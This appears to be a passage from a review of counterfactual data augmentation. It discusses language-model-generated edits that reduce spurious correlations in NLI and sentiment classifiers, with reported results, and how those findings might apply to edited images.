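Language models make edits much cheaper, and a researcher can choose which part of the text to change. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, used this to target the negation shortcut. In SNLI's training data, the phrase "nobody is" occurs in 1,784 hypotheses, all of them contradictions. Román Jaimes searched for such phrases and had GPT-5 mini rewrite the premise to change the label, leaving the hypothesis unchanged. Each phrase then appears equally often with two conflicting labels. Román Jaimes kept only the edits that two language models both accepted.

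A small classifier was trained on 14,631 edits and their originals, mixed with an equally large random sample of SNLI that was redrawn in each pass through the data. It got both the original and the edited version right in 81.0% of test pairs, up from 63.5%. Its accuracy on ordinary SNLI examples fell by about a point, to 88.4%. But the same procedure produced both the training edits and the 468 edited test examples, so the gain on test pairs doesn't show how well the classifier would handle other texts.

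*Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports a similar difference between edited and ordinary tests. The task is to identify the opinion about one aspect of a product or service, such as the food at a restaurant. Edits that passed validation raised performance on counterfactual test pairs from 62.8% to 74.6%, but raised ordinary accuracy only from 87.2% to 88.4%. Edits from a plain prompt raised performance on the counterfactual pairs to 68.7%, about half as large a gain.

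Results are more convincing when the test edits come from a different source than the training edits. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) trained classifiers on language-model edits and tested them on human edits. On a topic classification task, robustness generally improved across languages.

Other researchers have given up minimal edits to get more variety. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) allowed larger changes and in some settings got better results than human edits did. *CoBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) breaks a text into short statements, such as "their burger – feels – incredibly fresh". A language model changes the statements that determine the label and keeps those with suspected spurious words. The method then shuffles or deletes some of the other statements before the language model writes a new text. Jin and colleagues report that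 CoBA outperformed other augmentation methods in most of their tests.

Adding more edits can lower accuracy. *CREST* (2023) added generated edits to a large set of film reviews. When the number of edits equaled 4% of the set, accuracy improved on all the other review datasets tested, but when it reached 85%, accuracy on those datasets began to fall.

### Applying the results to images

Comparing edits with an equal amount of new data matters for images too, because extra examples alone can raise accuracy. *CORE* (2022), which presents a method of editing text, included a control with equally many additional real examples. Generating one more image costs little, which favours editing by Khashabi and colleagues' calculation, but the cost per usable edit also includes masks, checks and failed attempts, and it doubles if half of the edits fail.

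Testing outside the edited distribution is just as important, because the SVM's gain shrank on text from other websites, much as gains from background swapping shrink on photographs.

The argument about variety needs more care when applied to images, because most image edits preserve the label. If a label-changing edit misses a robust feature, the classifier learns to ignore something useful, whereas if a label-preserving edit misses a spurious feature, the classifier keeps a shortcut it already had.

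In Joshi and He's linear model, the second mistake is less harmful. When label-preserving edits replace the original data and randomize a quarter of the spurious features' strength, accuracy on the test where spurious features are unrelated to the label rises from 76.0% to 77.5%. Label-changing edits that cover a quarter of the robust features lower it to 69.1%. With half covered, accuracy is 79.3% for label-preserving edits and 76.0% for label-changing ones. Varied backgrounds are still useful, but swapping backgrounds with too little variety shouldn't teach a classifier to ignore the bird.

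Label-changing image edits are closer to the text experiments. Replacing a landbird with a waterbird changes shape, colour and bill together, so it covers more robust features than changing a single verb. But if the generator always painted gulls, the classifier would see no counterfactual ducks. A label-changing edit may also alter a spurious feature by accident, as the negation example shows. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) addresses this problem in reward models, which score language models' answers. Its training data combine pairs that differ in quality with pairs labelled as ties, in which only irrelevant properties should differ. An image dataset could similarly combine swapped birds with swapped backgrounds.

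Careful human edits can also leave traces. BERT distinguished original from rewritten film reviews with 77.3% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. For inference pairs, it did at most 3 percentage points better than always guessing "edited". As with generated images, a classifier could use such traces to keep relying on the shortcut, but the gains on other websites suggest that this was not the main effect.

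Inspection by people is a weaker safeguard for edited images than for edited text, because a reader can see every word of a sentence but not a faint pattern that a generator leaves in an image's pixels. The results with hand-edited text may therefore not hold for generated images.
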